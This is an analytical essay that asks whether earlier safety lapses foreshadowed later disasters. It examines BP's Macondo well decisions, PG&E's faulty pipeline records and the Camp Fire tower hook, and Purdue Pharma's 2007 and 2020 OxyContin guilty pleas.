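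A refinery's record of minor injuries, such as sprained ankles, is a poor guide to its risk of an explosion. Baker and colleagues found lapses more relevant to that risk at the five refineries, where BP was not making sure that staff inspected equipment, maintained critical alarms and investigated near misses on time. The panel also found that all five had tolerated serious departures from safe practice. But it did not find enough evidence to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety, and it doubted that such problems were limited to BP.

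### The decisions on the Macondo well

BP designed the Macondo well and directed the work on it. Transocean owned the rig and supplied most of its crew, and Halliburton pumped the cement. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, reconstructs the final days.

Drillers keep oil and gas out of a well with a column of heavy fluid, called mud. If the mud is too light, oil and gas flow in, and if it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and drains away. On 9 April the mud cracked the rock near the bottom of Macondo. The crew plugged the cracks, but BP decided it could not safely go much deeper and stopped at 18,360 feet instead of the planned 20,200. After that, its engineers worried above all about cracking the rock again.

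They then had to line the bottom of the well with steel pipe and seal it with cement. They could use a "long string", a continuous pipe running up to the seafloor, or hang a shorter liner from the pipe already in the well. The liner would be easier to cement, but it was more complex and in theory more likely to leak over the years. When early computer models suggested that the cement might not seal a long string reliably, the engineers switched to the liner. Others at BP resisted the change. An in-house expert then corrected some of the model's inputs, the results improved, and the engineers went back to the long string. The Commission did not establish that this choice helped cause the blowout, but found that it made the well harder to cement reliably.

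For cement to flow evenly around a pipe, the pipe has to hang in the middle of the hole, and crews fit devices called centralizers to keep it there. BP had planned on at least 16 but could get only six of the design it preferred. A Halliburton engineer's simulations suggested that six were too few, so a BP manager got permission to fly in 15 more of a different type. John Guide, who led BP's team for the well, objected that the new ones could come off during installation and that "it will take 10 hrs to install them". BP used only six. One of its engineers wrote that the team would "probably be fine" and that Guide was right about the "risk/reward equation". The Commission thought BP left out the extra centralizers because it feared they would get stuck. It could not say for certain whether their absence caused the blowout.

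BP also limited the amount of cement and had it pumped slowly, to keep the pressure on the rock low. The planned cement met federal rules but would reach only half as far above the oil and gas as BP's own guidelines required. Most of Halliburton's laboratory tests had found the cement mixture unstable. Halliburton probably pumped the cement before it had the result of the one arguably successful test.

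A team from another contractor, Schlumberger, was waiting on the rig to run a cement evaluation log, which uses sound to check the cement behind the pipe. BP sent the team home on the morning of 20 April because no fluid had been lost during the cementing. Oil Change International's *Time after time, it appears that BP made decisions* gives a congressional committee's estimate that the log would have taken 9 to 12 hours. Many companies leave this check until later, but BP's own investigators agreed that the Macondo team should have run the log or an equivalent check.

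That left one test of the cement at the bottom, the negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches whether it rises again, which would mean that something is leaking in. The crew lowered the pressure three times, and each time it rose again, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch. According to BP's two supervisors on the rig, a Transocean crew member attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above a closed valve pressed on the fluid below. The men then repeated the test on the kill line, a narrower pipe leading to the same place, and saw no flow for 30 minutes. They decided that the well was sealed, although the pressure in the first pipe was still 1,400. According to the Commission, only a leak could have caused that reading.

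Over the next two hours the crew replaced mud with lighter seawater and missed several signs that gas was entering the well. The first explosion came at about 9:49 that evening. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seafloor meant to seal the well in an emergency, failed to do so.

### Saving time and saving money

The National Commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo, including the ones on centralizers, the cement log and the pressure test. Each had a less risky alternative. Seven saved time, and it was unclear whether the other two did. BP's staff on shore made six of the nine, and the rest involved Halliburton, Transocean or BP's supervisors on the rig. Rig time is expensive, so saving time also saved money, but the Commission wrote in a footnote that it could not say whether anyone had consciously taken a greater risk because it was cheaper. Its chief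 counsel, Fred Bartlit, said he had seen no evidence that those responsible on the rig had deliberately cut corners, as Mother Jones (2011) reported.

Two less-discussed choices come closest to showing such a motive. Before the pressure test, the crew needed a spacer, a fluid that separates the mud from the seawater. BP had them use leftover chemicals that nobody had properly tested for this purpose, so that it could dump them at sea instead of taking them ashore as hazardous waste. The mixture may have clogged the kill line, which would explain the reassuring pressure reading there.

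The other choice concerned a lockdown sleeve, a device that holds the top of the pipe in place. BP wanted the Deepwater Horizon to fit it because a later rig would have taken longer. ProgramBusiness' *The Final Oil Spill Report Puts Majority of Blame for Gulf Disaster* (2011) puts the saving at five and a half days and $2 million, but attributes it to leaving the sleeve out. To avoid damaging the sleeve, BP planned to fit it last, so it chose to put the final cement plug 3,300 feet below the seafloor, much deeper than usual. BP also wanted to set the plug in seawater, so the crew had to remove much of the heavy mud first. Saving rig time was therefore probably one reason for this very risky step.

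Some evidence also weakens the parallel with Deepwater Horizon. BP stopped drilling almost 2,000 feet short of its planned depth for safety reasons, and some of its managers tried to get more centralizers to the rig at short notice. The unusual cementing plan came mostly from fear of cracking the rock, which was a real danger. Cost pressure is much better documented at Texas City and in Alaska than at Macondo.

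### How well the earlier record fits

The Texas City explosion and the largest spill in the North Slope's history were both grave failures, so if they foreshadowed the worse Deepwater Horizon blowout, they did so as major accidents rather than small lapses. The smaller lapses came earlier, and included the neglected valves of 2001 and the pipeline that BP had not cleaned for years. Another came in November 2003, when a gas line ruptured on BP's Forties Alpha platform in the North Sea and flooded it with methane, which did not ignite. BP admitted that it had broken the law by letting pipes corrode and paid a fine of $290,000. The size of the fine did not reflect the danger, since a gas accident on another company's platform, Piper Alpha, had killed 167 people in 1988.

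The engineering link between these events and Macondo is weak. Corroded pipes, an outdated refinery unit and a poor cement job are different hazards, and different parts of BP were responsible for them. The Commission noted that BP's recent safety record in offshore drilling in the Gulf was "reportedly excellent". It listed 79 accidents in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009 in which a company lost control of a well. Five involved BP, and four of those were in 2001 and 2002. One cannot say whether five is a lot without knowing how many wells each company drilled. Still, BP's recent drilling record alone gave little cause for alarm.

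The earlier accidents resemble Deepwater Horizon more closely in how BP managed risk, which people had described before the blowout. In May 2007 Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told a House subcommittee that the causes of the Prudhoe Bay leaks had "strong echoes in Texas City". Snow (2007), in *US House cites similar problems with BP pipeline, refinery*, reported that the common factors she named included budget and production pressure, poor control of the safety of changes, lessons that did not reach the people who needed them, and too much decentralisation.

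Poor control of changes was clearly a problem at Macondo. BP revised its plan for closing up the well several times in the final two weeks, and the Commission found no evidence that anyone formally assessed the risks of the changes. Failure to pass on lessons was also a problem, but the most striking example comes from Transocean.

On 23 December 2009, a crew on a Transocean rig in the North Sea was replacing mud with seawater after a successful pressure test when the barrier they had tested failed. Gas entered the pipe above the well, and mud poured onto the rig floor before the crew managed to close the well. Transocean lost 11 days of work and more than £5 million. The company prepared a presentation warning that "Tested barriers can fail" and sent an advisory to some of its North Sea rigs on 14 April 2010, six days before the blowout. Neither reached the Deepwater Horizon. Transocean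 has argued that the incident had no bearing on Macondo, but the Commission called the differences between the two "largely cosmetic".

This near miss was much smaller than Texas City, but it involved almost exactly the same hazard as the blowout and was on record beforehand, so it is a better precursor than anything in BP's own history. But the lapse was another company's, which counts against explaining the blowout by BP's character. So does Halliburton's decision to use a cement mixture that had failed its tests. The Commission blamed management failures across the industry, and the more widespread those failures were, the less BP's record set it apart.

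The warnings about BP were nonetheless real, and some were public. The 2001 and 2004 reviews were confidential, but Baker and colleagues and Merritt had openly described BP's weaknesses three years before the blowout. Their warnings are better evidence than the "eerie resemblance" between Texas City and Macondo that a Chemical Safety Board investigator described after the blowout, according to Insurance Journal (2012). However, none of the earlier warnings mentioned drilling in the Gulf. BP also appeared to be improving. The expert who monitored its response to the Baker panel found that its refineries had met nearly all their targets for 2009, though he added that much work remained. Someone who had followed all this would have been right to expect another serious accident at BP, but would probably have expected it at a refinery.

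## Did Pacific Gas and Electric's missing gas records foreshadow San Bruno and the Camp Fire?

BP's accidents at a refinery and an oilfield were a poor guide to what would go wrong on one of its wells. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity to much of northern California, raises the same difficulty. In September 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, and killed eight people. Eight years later one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed the town of Paradise. PG&E had kept poor records of both the pipeline and the power line. It is easy to see how a mistake in the records could lead to a burst pipe, but much harder to see what anyone could have learned from PG&E's gas records about a fire under an electricity tower.

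### Why a pipe's records matter

Every gas transmission pipeline has a maximum pressure at which its operator may run it. Nobody can judge the strength of a buried pipe by looking at it, so engineers calculate the maximum from what they know about the pipe. Leaving aside a correction for temperature, the standard American formula is:

P = (2 × S × t ÷ D) × F × E

P is the maximum pressure, S the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the wall and D the pipe's diameter. F is a safety factor, which is lower where more people live nearby. E depends on the type of lengthwise seam, if any. It is 1 for seamless pipe and as low as 0.6 for the weakest kinds of welded pipe. If the records list a badly welded pipe as seamless, the calculated maximum will be too high.

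An operator can test a pipe's strength by filling it with water at well above its working pressure and seeing whether it holds. But federal and Californian regulators had exempted existing pipelines from this test. For pipes built before 1970, an operator could instead keep to the highest pressure it had used in the past if it judged the pipe to be in satisfactory condition, a judgement that also depends on the records.

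In 1956, PG&E moved a stretch of Line 132, its 30-inch pipeline at San Bruno, to make way for new housing. The new stretch included six short pieces of pipe welded end to end. PG&E's survey sheets and charts listed the pipe there as seamless, according to ISHN, a trade magazine on industrial safety. In fact it had seams, and on one of the six pieces the lengthwise seam was only partly welded. The National Transportation Safety Board found that five of the six pieces would not have met the industry's standards even in 1956. It concluded in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) that the bad weld would have been visible to the people who installed the pipe.

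A crack in that weld grew for 54 years. On the evening of 9 September 2010, badly planned electrical work at a PG&E gas terminal let the pressure in the line rise, and the seam split even though the pressure was still below the line's official maximum. The explosion threw a 28-foot length of pipe 100 feet, and the fire destroyed 38 homes. PG&E took 95 minutes to shut off the gas.

The pipe was weak regardless of what its record said, but the error in the record hid the weakness from the people whose job was to find it. Gas companies run "integrity management" programmes, in which they rank their pipelines by risk and inspect the riskiest. The ranking depends on accurate information about each pipe, and the NTSB found that PG&E's programme had failed to detect the defective section. Within four months of the explosion, the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported, the board urgently recommended that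 PG&E search for "traceable, verifiable, and complete" records of its untested pipes in populated areas and set each line's pressure according to its weakest part. Where PG&E could not find such records, it was to test the pipe.

PG&E accepted that its records had been wrong about the type of pipe. It also stressed that the investigators had not yet determined the cause, according to ENR's *NTSB San Bruno Explosion Report Centers on Pipeline Seam Welds*.

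### Money collected for safety

PG&E's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, sets customer rates to cover the company's expected costs and a profit. If PG&E spends less on maintenance than expected, it can keep some of the difference. The commission had Overland Consulting examine whether this had happened.

Overland found that between 1999 and 2010 PG&E collected more than $50 million to improve its gas distribution pipes but did not spend it on them. Overland could not say exactly where the money had gone, but blamed ineffective executive management (Associated Press' *Audit* (2013)). From 2003 to 2010 the distribution business also collected $202 million more than its authorised profit. That total includes unspent money for safety, billing and administration, according to Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*. PG&E disputed some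 of the findings and told reporters that it had spent more than it collected in recent years (Insurance Journal).

Distribution pipes, usually no more than a couple of inches across, bring gas to homes and businesses. Line 132 was not a distribution pipe, so the $50 million is only indirect evidence about San Bruno. An earlier Overland audit is more relevant because it covered pipeline safety in the three years before the explosion. *PG&E diverted safety money for profits, bonuses* (2012), a set of newspaper stories copied to an internet forum, quotes the auditors as saying that the "low priority" PG&E gave to safety was "well outside industry practice".

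*Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, by the consulting firm Brattle, reached a different conclusion from the regulator's auditors. It examined twelve years of spending in PG&E's gas transmission and storage business and found that the company had spent at least as much as its rates allowed. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can spend its whole budget and still neglect its oldest pipes. But the evidence that PG&E saved money on pipelines like Line 132 is more disputed than the headlines about the audits suggest.

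### What the jury decided

In April 2014 a grand jury charged PG&E in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2014) with twelve violations of the Natural Gas Pipeline Safety Act. A second indictment in July added more of these counts and a charge of obstructing the NTSB (U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Charged With Obstruction Of The Investigation*). Eleven pipeline counts and the obstruction charge were left by the time the jury reached its verdict in August 2016. Egelko (2016), in *PG&E Convicted Of Obstructing Blast Probe, Breaking Safety Laws*, gives the division:

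| Charge | Counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly failing to inspect and test gas lines for potential dangers | 5 | Guilty |
| Deliberately failing to keep proper records of tests and repairs | 6 | Not guilty |
| Obstructing the NTSB's investigation | 1 | Guilty |

Pacific Gas and Electric was convicted of failing to gather the information needed to evaluate threats to pipelines and of deliberately not classifying a line as high risk, according to ABC News' *California Utility Guilty Of Obstructing Investigators* (2016).

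The obstruction count concerned a policy that PG&E gave the NTSB during its investigation. Under it, the company did not treat many of its oldest urban pipelines as high risk. PG&E later wrote to the NTSB to withdraw the document, calling it an unapproved draft sent by mistake. But according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding And Multiple Violations*, the company had followed the policy from 2009 until April 2011.

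The jury acquitted PG&E on every record-keeping count, although prosecutors said after the verdict that the trial evidence had shown wilful failures. Jurors may well have thought the records were bad without being sure that PG&E had deliberately left them that way. The company argued that its employees had done their best with ambiguous regulations (Thanawala, 2016, *PG&E found guilty of obstructing investigators*).

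None of the counts was for the eight deaths. The maximum fine was $3 million, although prosecutors had originally sought $562 million (KQED (2016)). The judge also sentenced PG&E to five years of probation (U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*), so it was under court supervision from 2017 to 2022.

### From the records to San Bruno

A wrong entry on a chart is a very small lapse, but this one had a direct physical connection to the explosion. Investigators found the error only after the pipe had burst, so no one outside PG&E could have used it as a warning.

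Before the San Bruno explosion in September 2010, the public record contained two accidents in which PG&E similarly did not know what pipe it had in the ground and was slow to respond when it failed. In 1981 a PG&E gas pipeline leaked in San Francisco, and the NTSB found inaccurate records, first responders who had not learned how to close the valves, and long delays in shutting off the gas. In December 2008 a PG&E pipeline exploded in Rancho Cordova, near Sacramento. PG&E had installed a piece of pipe that did not meet its specifications and was never meant for use, and it first sent someone unqualified to deal with the emergency.

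These accidents involved the same hazard as San Bruno, and PG&E's gas business was responsible for all three. That makes them better evidence than Texas City was for Deepwater Horizon. A careful reader of the NTSB's reports could have concluded early in 2010 that PG&E might not know which of its old pipes were weak. But the two earlier accidents were 27 years apart, and we would have to compare PG&E with other gas companies to know whether two such failures were unusual. The NTSB called them evidence of a "systemic problem" only in 2011, after the San Bruno explosion.

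There is little evidence that cost affected any particular decision about Line 132. The closest case is PG&E's policy on old urban pipelines, since ranking them as high risk would have obliged the company to assess them properly. But the bad weld dated from 1956, and regulators had excused PG&E from the test that would probably have exposed it.

### The hook on Tower 27/222

The Caribou-Palermo power line runs through the Feather River Canyon, in the mountains north-east of Paradise. The Great Western Power Company built it between 1919 and 1921, and PG&E acquired it in 1930. The fullest account of its failure is the Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020). The report is a prosecutor's document, but it draws on a year of grand jury testimony and many of PG&E's emails. Long (2020) attached its full text to *Comments of The Utility Reform Network on the Request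 for Safety Certification*, a consumer group's case against giving PG&E a state safety certificate.

An iron hook on Tower 27/222 held up a string of insulators that carried a live cable. The hook hung through a hole in a metal plate, and as the wind moved the hook, the edge of the hole cut a groove into it. After about 97 years the groove was seven-eighths of an inch deep in a hook fifteen-sixteenths of an inch thick. Early on 8 November 2018 the hook broke. The cable touched the steel tower, and molten metal fell and ignited the dry brush below. By 7:44 that morning the fire had reached Paradise, seven miles away.

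The district attorney attributed 84 deaths directly to the Camp Fire. Cal Fire, the state fire service, counted 85 (BTW Media (2026)).

PG&E knew about this kind of wear in 1987, when its laboratory examined a worn hook from a Bay Area tower that was probably part of the same original line. The company sent photographs to its inspectors and told them to make hooks a priority. At that time, inspectors patrolled the Caribou-Palermo line three times a year and climbed 5 per cent of its towers annually. PG&E stopped routine climbing in 1995. From 2005 it required one ground inspection every five years and a helicopter patrol in each of the other years.

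The inspectors told investigators that they could not see wear on the hooks from the air or the ground. The patrols had also become faster. In 2001 a helicopter patrol of the line took about ten hours. In 2018 one inspector covered this line and five others, 1,708 structures in all, in 5.7 hours, or about twelve seconds per structure. KQED (2019) reported that state regulators' investigators also criticised PG&E for its long-term failure to inspect the tower close up.

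Some of the inspection records were wrong. Five towers collapsed in December 2012 and a sixth needed replacing, but PG&E's reports for 2013, 2014 and 2015 recorded inspections of them. Somebody had bolted new plates onto Tower 27/222 because the original holes were badly worn, and PG&E could not say who had done it, when or why.

### Did PG&E refuse to replace the line?

In 2007 a PG&E employee asked for $800,000 to start replacing towers and cable on a "dilapidated" section of the line, where he thought failure was "imminent". Managers approved $200,000 after he removed those words. In 2009 they cancelled the project because it fell below the cut-off for the next year's budget. The project manager objected that "we could be picking up these towers out of the Feather River Canyon".

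Finishing the project would not have replaced the hook that broke, because the section was about twenty miles up the line from Tower 27/222. The episode is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that PG&E chose money over safety. Both employees also later told investigators that they had exaggerated the danger to win funding. They had reasons to say so after a fatal fire, but their account is plausible because engineers competing for a budget do exaggerate.

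The evidence about inspections is stronger. PG&E paid for them from its expense budget and could keep any savings as profit, whereas it could charge replacements to customers and earn a return on them. Supervisors' bonuses depended partly on keeping to the inspection budget. The 2014 ground inspection was allotted 89.5 hours and took 121, but a secretary moved enough hours to other projects to bring the recorded total down to 91. A 2016 email mentions "Expense reduction pressures being pushed down on Transmission Operations". The district attorney's conclusion that PG&E saved money by making inspections less thorough seems well founded.

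However, PG&E's yearly capital spending on transmission rose from about $406 million in 2007 to more than $1.1 billion in 2016. Managers allocated the money mainly by how many customers would lose power in a failure, and this line had only one dedicated customer, a power station. Like BP's corrosion team in Alaska, they neglected a place that their own risk measure rated as unimportant. The division that maintained the towers and the one that maintained the cables also each assumed that the hooks were the other's job.

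In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. It thereby accepted that it had been reckless, meaning that it knew of a substantial risk of fire and ignored it. The company still maintained that it valued public safety above everything else (KPBS). It paid the maximum fine of $3.5 million, and prosecutors charged no individuals because they lacked the evidence (One News Page's *Profits over safety*).

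### Weather and regulation

A broken hook causes a disaster only if the ground is dry and the wind is strong. In September 2008 a connector failed on another tower of the same line and started a fire that burned about five acres, compared with 153,336 acres in the Camp Fire. PG&E's maintenance was much the same in both years, so the difference must come mostly from the weather, the vegetation and luck. A warming climate makes dry, windy autumn days more dangerous, so PG&E was running an older line in worse conditions every year. These conditions help explain the scale of the fire, but they do less to excuse the company. In 2014, during a historic drought in California, a PG&E employee gave a low risk score to replacing the collapsed towers, on the grounds that the temporary poles would fall only in heavy rain, when "no wildfires are possible".

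Regulators also left PG&E largely free to decide how often to climb its towers. California required each utility to write inspection procedures for its transmission lines and follow them. Stricter rules for areas with a high fire risk took effect only in January 2018. Other companies also did without regular climbs. In a 2003 survey of 104 electricity companies worldwide, only 63 per cent used climbing inspections, on average about every four years.

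### From gas to electricity

By the time of the Camp Fire in 2018, PG&E's gas record included six felony convictions and an explosion that killed eight people, so it was no longer a history of small lapses. A cracked weld underground also has almost nothing in common with a worn hook on a mountain tower, and different staff looked after them. Any connection between the gas record and the fire has to come from the company's management or its finances.

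After the Camp Fire, the district attorney argued that it was connected to San Bruno. In a passage that Long quotes, he wrote that the San Bruno felonies concerned inspection and record-keeping, and that "similar reckless and criminal" practices had led to the manslaughter convictions. His point about inspection is good, because PG&E relied in both its gas and electric businesses on methods that could not have found the defect. His point about record-keeping is legally weaker, because the jury had acquitted PG&E on those counts, but it is a fair description of how the company worked. The federal judge supervising PG&E's probation, also writing after the fire, went further in April 2020, saying that the company had "cheated on maintenance of its grid" to pay for dividends, bonuses and political contributions.

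As with Boeing, the dates are a problem. PG&E ended routine climbing in 1995, cut inspections again in 2005 and cancelled the tower project in 2009, all before San Bruno, so lessons from the explosion could have foreshadowed only whether PG&E would correct those decisions. After 2011, anyone who had read the NTSB's findings had good reason to ask whether PG&E knew any more about the condition of its old power lines than of its old pipes. It did not, and in 2013 it set up a committee to look for cheaper ways to patrol the lines. But nobody seems to have put that question in writing before the Camp Fire.

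PG&E's electricity business had closer precursors to the Camp Fire. The 2008 fire was small and on the same line, and it also started when a part on a tower failed. PG&E's records contain no investigation of why that part failed. After the towers collapsed in 2012, a PG&E engineer recommended inspecting similar ones nearby, but nobody did. These lapses meet the tests of size and shared hazard much better than San Bruno does, though most of them were known only inside the company.

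Even these did not single out Tower 27/222. After the fire, the engineering firm Exponent compared the Caribou-Palermo line with similar PG&E lines. Caribou-Palermo had the most urgent defects, partly because of its design and the canyon's long spells of wind, but inspectors had missed defects on all the other lines too, and those lines had not caused a fire like the Camp Fire. Closer inspection might not have been enough either. In September and October 2018, PG&E crews climbed about 80 of the line's towers, mostly on a different section. After the fire, inspectors found defects on many of those towers that the climbers had not reported.

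## Did Purdue Pharma's 2007 guilty plea foreshadow its 2020 one?

Purdue Pharma's two guilty pleas have much more in common than PG&E's pipeline explosion and its wildfire. Both pleas concerned OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, and the same family owned the company throughout. In May 2007 an affiliate of Purdue admitted that it had marketed the drug fraudulently. In November 2020 Purdue admitted to crimes that, according to the charges, had begun in the month of the first plea.

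### What the company admitted in 2007

Purdue's market research had found that OxyContin's biggest drawback was its potential for abuse. Between December 1995 and June 2001, some Purdue supervisors and employees told doctors that the drug was less addictive, less open to abuse and less likely to cause withdrawal than other painkillers. The company agreed to these facts, according to *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc., et al* (Jones, 2007), the opinion in which Judge James Jones accepted the pleas.

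*The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia, 2007) describes how Purdue misled doctors about OxyContin. Trainers used graphs that exaggerated how steady OxyContin kept the drug's level in the blood, since a steadier level was supposed to mean less euphoria. Sales representatives told doctors that abusers would struggle to extract the oxycodone from a tablet, although Purdue's own study showed that they could easily extract about 68 per cent of it. Representatives also handed out a journal article, drafted by Purdue employees, to persuade doctors that patients on low doses could stop suddenly without withdrawal symptoms. In February 2001 a review of the data behind the article listed eleven patients with possible withdrawal symptoms. Supervisors and employees decided not to write up the findings, partly because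 doing so might "add to the current negative press".

The Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to felony misbranding of a drug with intent to defraud or mislead. Three executives, Michael Friedman, Howard Udell and Paul Goldenheim, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. The charges against them rested on their positions, and prosecutors did not allege that they had known of the fraud. Judge Jones thought it a close question whether to send them to prison, but decided against it because the government had no proof that they had known.

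Published totals for the 2007 penalties differ. Jones gives $600 million, which covers only the company's payments. The largest were a forfeiture of $276.1 million, $160 million for false claims to government health programmes and $130 million for private claims. The criminal fine was $500,000, the legal maximum. The U.S. Attorney's Office gives $634.5 million because it also counts $34.5 million from the three executives and their fines of $5,000 each. The Pharma Letter's *Purdue pleads guilty to OxyContin charge* (2007) attributes a total of more than $700 million to the Food and Drug Administration's criminal investigators. The itemised payments add up to less, so this total must either count something else or be a mistake.

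Purdue Pharma, which sold OxyContin, did not plead guilty itself in 2007, but an affiliate did. The company gave no answer when Corporate Crime Reporter, a legal newsletter, asked why. One likely reason is that a conviction can shut a drug company out of Medicare and the other federal health programmes, as Purdue Pharma accepted would happen to it after its own plea in 2020. In 2007 it signed a corporate integrity agreement instead. Prosecutors promised not to bring further charges if it signed this agreement and kept to the rest of the deal, according to *Attachment C to Plea Agreement*.

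### What the integrity agreement checked

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* bound Purdue Pharma for the usual five years. The company had to keep a senior compliance officer who reported to its board at least quarterly and did not answer to its general counsel or chief financial officer. It also had to train its staff every year, run a complaint hotline and tell the inspector general about any probable violation within 30 days of identifying it. Purdue already had much of this in place, including the officer and the hotline.

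Two of the required policies dealt with matters that later got Purdue into trouble. Purdue had to design sales staff's pay and bonuses so that they did not encourage improper promotion, and its payments to doctors for speaking or consulting had to serve "legitimate and lawful purposes".

The main check on what sales representatives said was a review of doctors' questions, which might reveal improper claims. Purdue's medical staff had to log every question they received about the company's products. At least twice a year, the compliance officer reviewed a random sample of 75 questions asked after a representative's visit about subjects such as addiction, withdrawal or abuse. Purdue also had to hire outside reviewers, who examined its promotional systems in the second and fourth years and its transactions every year.

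This was a sensible way to catch the 2007 offence, but it was less suited to most of what Purdue admitted in 2020. Those admissions concerned what Purdue told the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and which doctors its representatives visited, and doctors who sell prescriptions to addicts have little reason to write in with questions about addiction.

In May 2007 the inspector general, Daniel Levinson, said the settlement "ensures strict compliance in the future". His office closed the integrity agreement in January 2013. Purdue has since admitted to two conspiracies that began during the agreement or just before it.

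### What the company admitted in 2020

Opioid manufacturers must have effective controls against diversion, the leakage of prescription drugs to people who abuse or sell them. The DEA enforces this rule. It also limits how much of these drugs companies may make each year, and sets the limit partly from manufacturers' own data on legitimate prescriptions.

Since 2002 Purdue had required its sales staff to report doctors who showed signs of diversion, such as long queues of patients or extremely short appointments. Senior employees reviewed the reports and put some doctors on a list called Region Zero, whom representatives were to stop visiting. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P* (2020), the company admitted that it had conspired to defraud the DEA from about May 2007 to about March 2017. The admission covered more than a hundred prescribers whom Purdue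 had failed to report properly or had kept visiting, despite having enough information to know better. When Purdue asked the DEA for permission to make more opioids, it also described the sales it used to support the request as being for medical use, without disclosing that Region Zero doctors had written more than 1.4 million of the OxyContin prescriptions.

Purdue also admitted to two conspiracies to pay kickbacks. From about June 2009 to March 2017, it paid two doctors speaking fees and other sums, partly to get them to prescribe more of its opioids. In 2016 it paid $959,700 to Practice Fusion, whose software many doctors used for patient records. In return, the company had its software prompt doctors to assess patients' pain and write a treatment plan. A Purdue marketing employee had written on an internal form that the objective was to increase prescriptions of long-acting opioids, the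 type Purdue sold.

### Sales pressure between the pleas

The civil settlement attached to the plea agreement contains a long account of Purdue's sales campaigns from 2010 to 2018. These are the government's allegations, and Purdue denied them apart from what it admitted in its plea, but they quote many company emails and presentations.

In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush, and so harder to snort or inject. Sales fell at once. By June 2011 managers had cut an OxyContin sales forecast from $3.9 billion to $2.8 billion. Purdue attributed about 40 per cent of the fall in prescriptions to Region Zero doctors, which implies that much of its earlier revenue had come from abuse.

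The Sackler family, who owned the company, held several seats on its board and pressed the executives to sell more. In January 2010, before the new tablet came out, Richard Sackler objected that a 3 per cent growth target was too low. In July 2012 Mortimer Sackler wrote to other directors that they should start looking for a new chief executive.

In May 2013, four months after the integrity agreement closed, Purdue hired McKinsey, which the settlement does not name, to find ways of increasing its revenue from OxyContin. McKinsey proposed a plan called "Turbocharging the Sales Engine", which Purdue adopted as Evolve to Excellence. McKinsey divided prescribers into ten groups, mainly by how many opioids they prescribed. The top five groups contained less than 7 per cent of prescribers but wrote about as many opioid prescriptions as everyone else combined. According to McKinsey, visits from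 sales representatives raised prescriptions by 53 per cent among the heaviest prescribers, compared with 33 per cent in the middle groups. Purdue therefore told its representatives to visit the top four groups at least 24 times a year, and gave them less say over whom they saw.

Purdue's own studies had found that abuse and diversion were concentrated among a small number of heavy prescribers. A plan to visit heavy prescribers more often was therefore bound to include some of these doctors, along with others who prescribed a lot of opioids because they treated many patients in severe pain. One doctor, whom pharmacists called the "Candyman", went onto Region Zero in August 2010. Purdue let its representatives visit her again from October 2011, and they did so until 2018. Another doctor was at one time the highest-volume prescriber of opioids in Medicare. Purdue received at least five reports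 about him in little more than a year, but told its representatives to keep visiting him until he lost his medical licence in 2013.

The dates are only weak evidence that the end of the integrity agreement led to the 2013 plan, because Purdue had been directing its representatives to the top three groups of prescribers since 2010, while the agreement was in force. The fall in sales probably mattered more. But it does not explain how the deception of the DEA began, since Purdue admitted that the deception was under way three years before sales fell.

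### The sentence of April 2026

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, and the parties agreed to postpone sentencing for its 2020 plea until there was a plan to reorganise the company. On 28 April 2026, Judge Madeline Cox Arleo imposed a $3.544 billion fine and a $2 billion forfeiture, a total that Hagstrom (2026), in *Purdue Pharma sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case*, rounds to $5.5 billion. Reports of $8.3 billion, such as one from the news agency AP, also include a $2.8 billion civil claim.

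The federal government agreed to collect only $225 million of this. It credited money going to states, tribes and local governments against up to $1.775 billion of the forfeiture. The fine became a claim on a bankrupt company that could not pay all its creditors. The plea agreement ruled out probation, so no court will supervise the company as one supervised PG&E.

Arleo listened to victims and their relatives for about five hours, and many of them asked her to reject the deal. She accepted it but called Purdue's conduct a "purposeful, intentional and sophisticated crime scheme". She also criticised the government for approving OxyContin and missing signs of abuse, and prosecutors for not charging any individuals. She said she had sent drug dealers to prison for selling the same pills, whereas "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence".

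The sentence cleared the way for a settlement of thousands of lawsuits. Members of the Sackler family will pay up to $7 billion over 15 years. They received about $10.7 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2018, although they said nearly half went on taxes for the business. A new company, Knoa Pharma, replaces Purdue under the settlement, which Purdue expected to take effect as early as 1 May 2026. The states appoint Knoa's board, and its purpose is to combat the opioid crisis. In 2007 the government imposed rules on Purdue but left the same owners in control.

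### Was it foreshadowing or repetition?

The first offence was a felony that lasted more than five years, not a small lapse, and Jones noted that the company's payments were reportedly among the largest in the history of the pharmaceutical industry. The closest thing to a small lapse was the 2001 decision not to write up the findings on withdrawal, which may have seemed minor to the people who made it. But that decision was part of the same fraud, and prosecutors made it public only with the plea. The Purdue case therefore provides no evidence that minor lapses foreshadow major ones.

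The hazards in Purdue's two cases were much more alike than those in the Boeing, BP or PG&E cases. In both, the danger was addiction to and abuse of OxyContin, and the offences involved the company's sales operation. According to the 2007 *Agreed Statement of Facts*, the same owners had held Purdue Frederick since 1952. In 2020 prosecutors and Purdue agreed to add two points to the company's culpability score under the sentencing guidelines' rule on similar prior misconduct.

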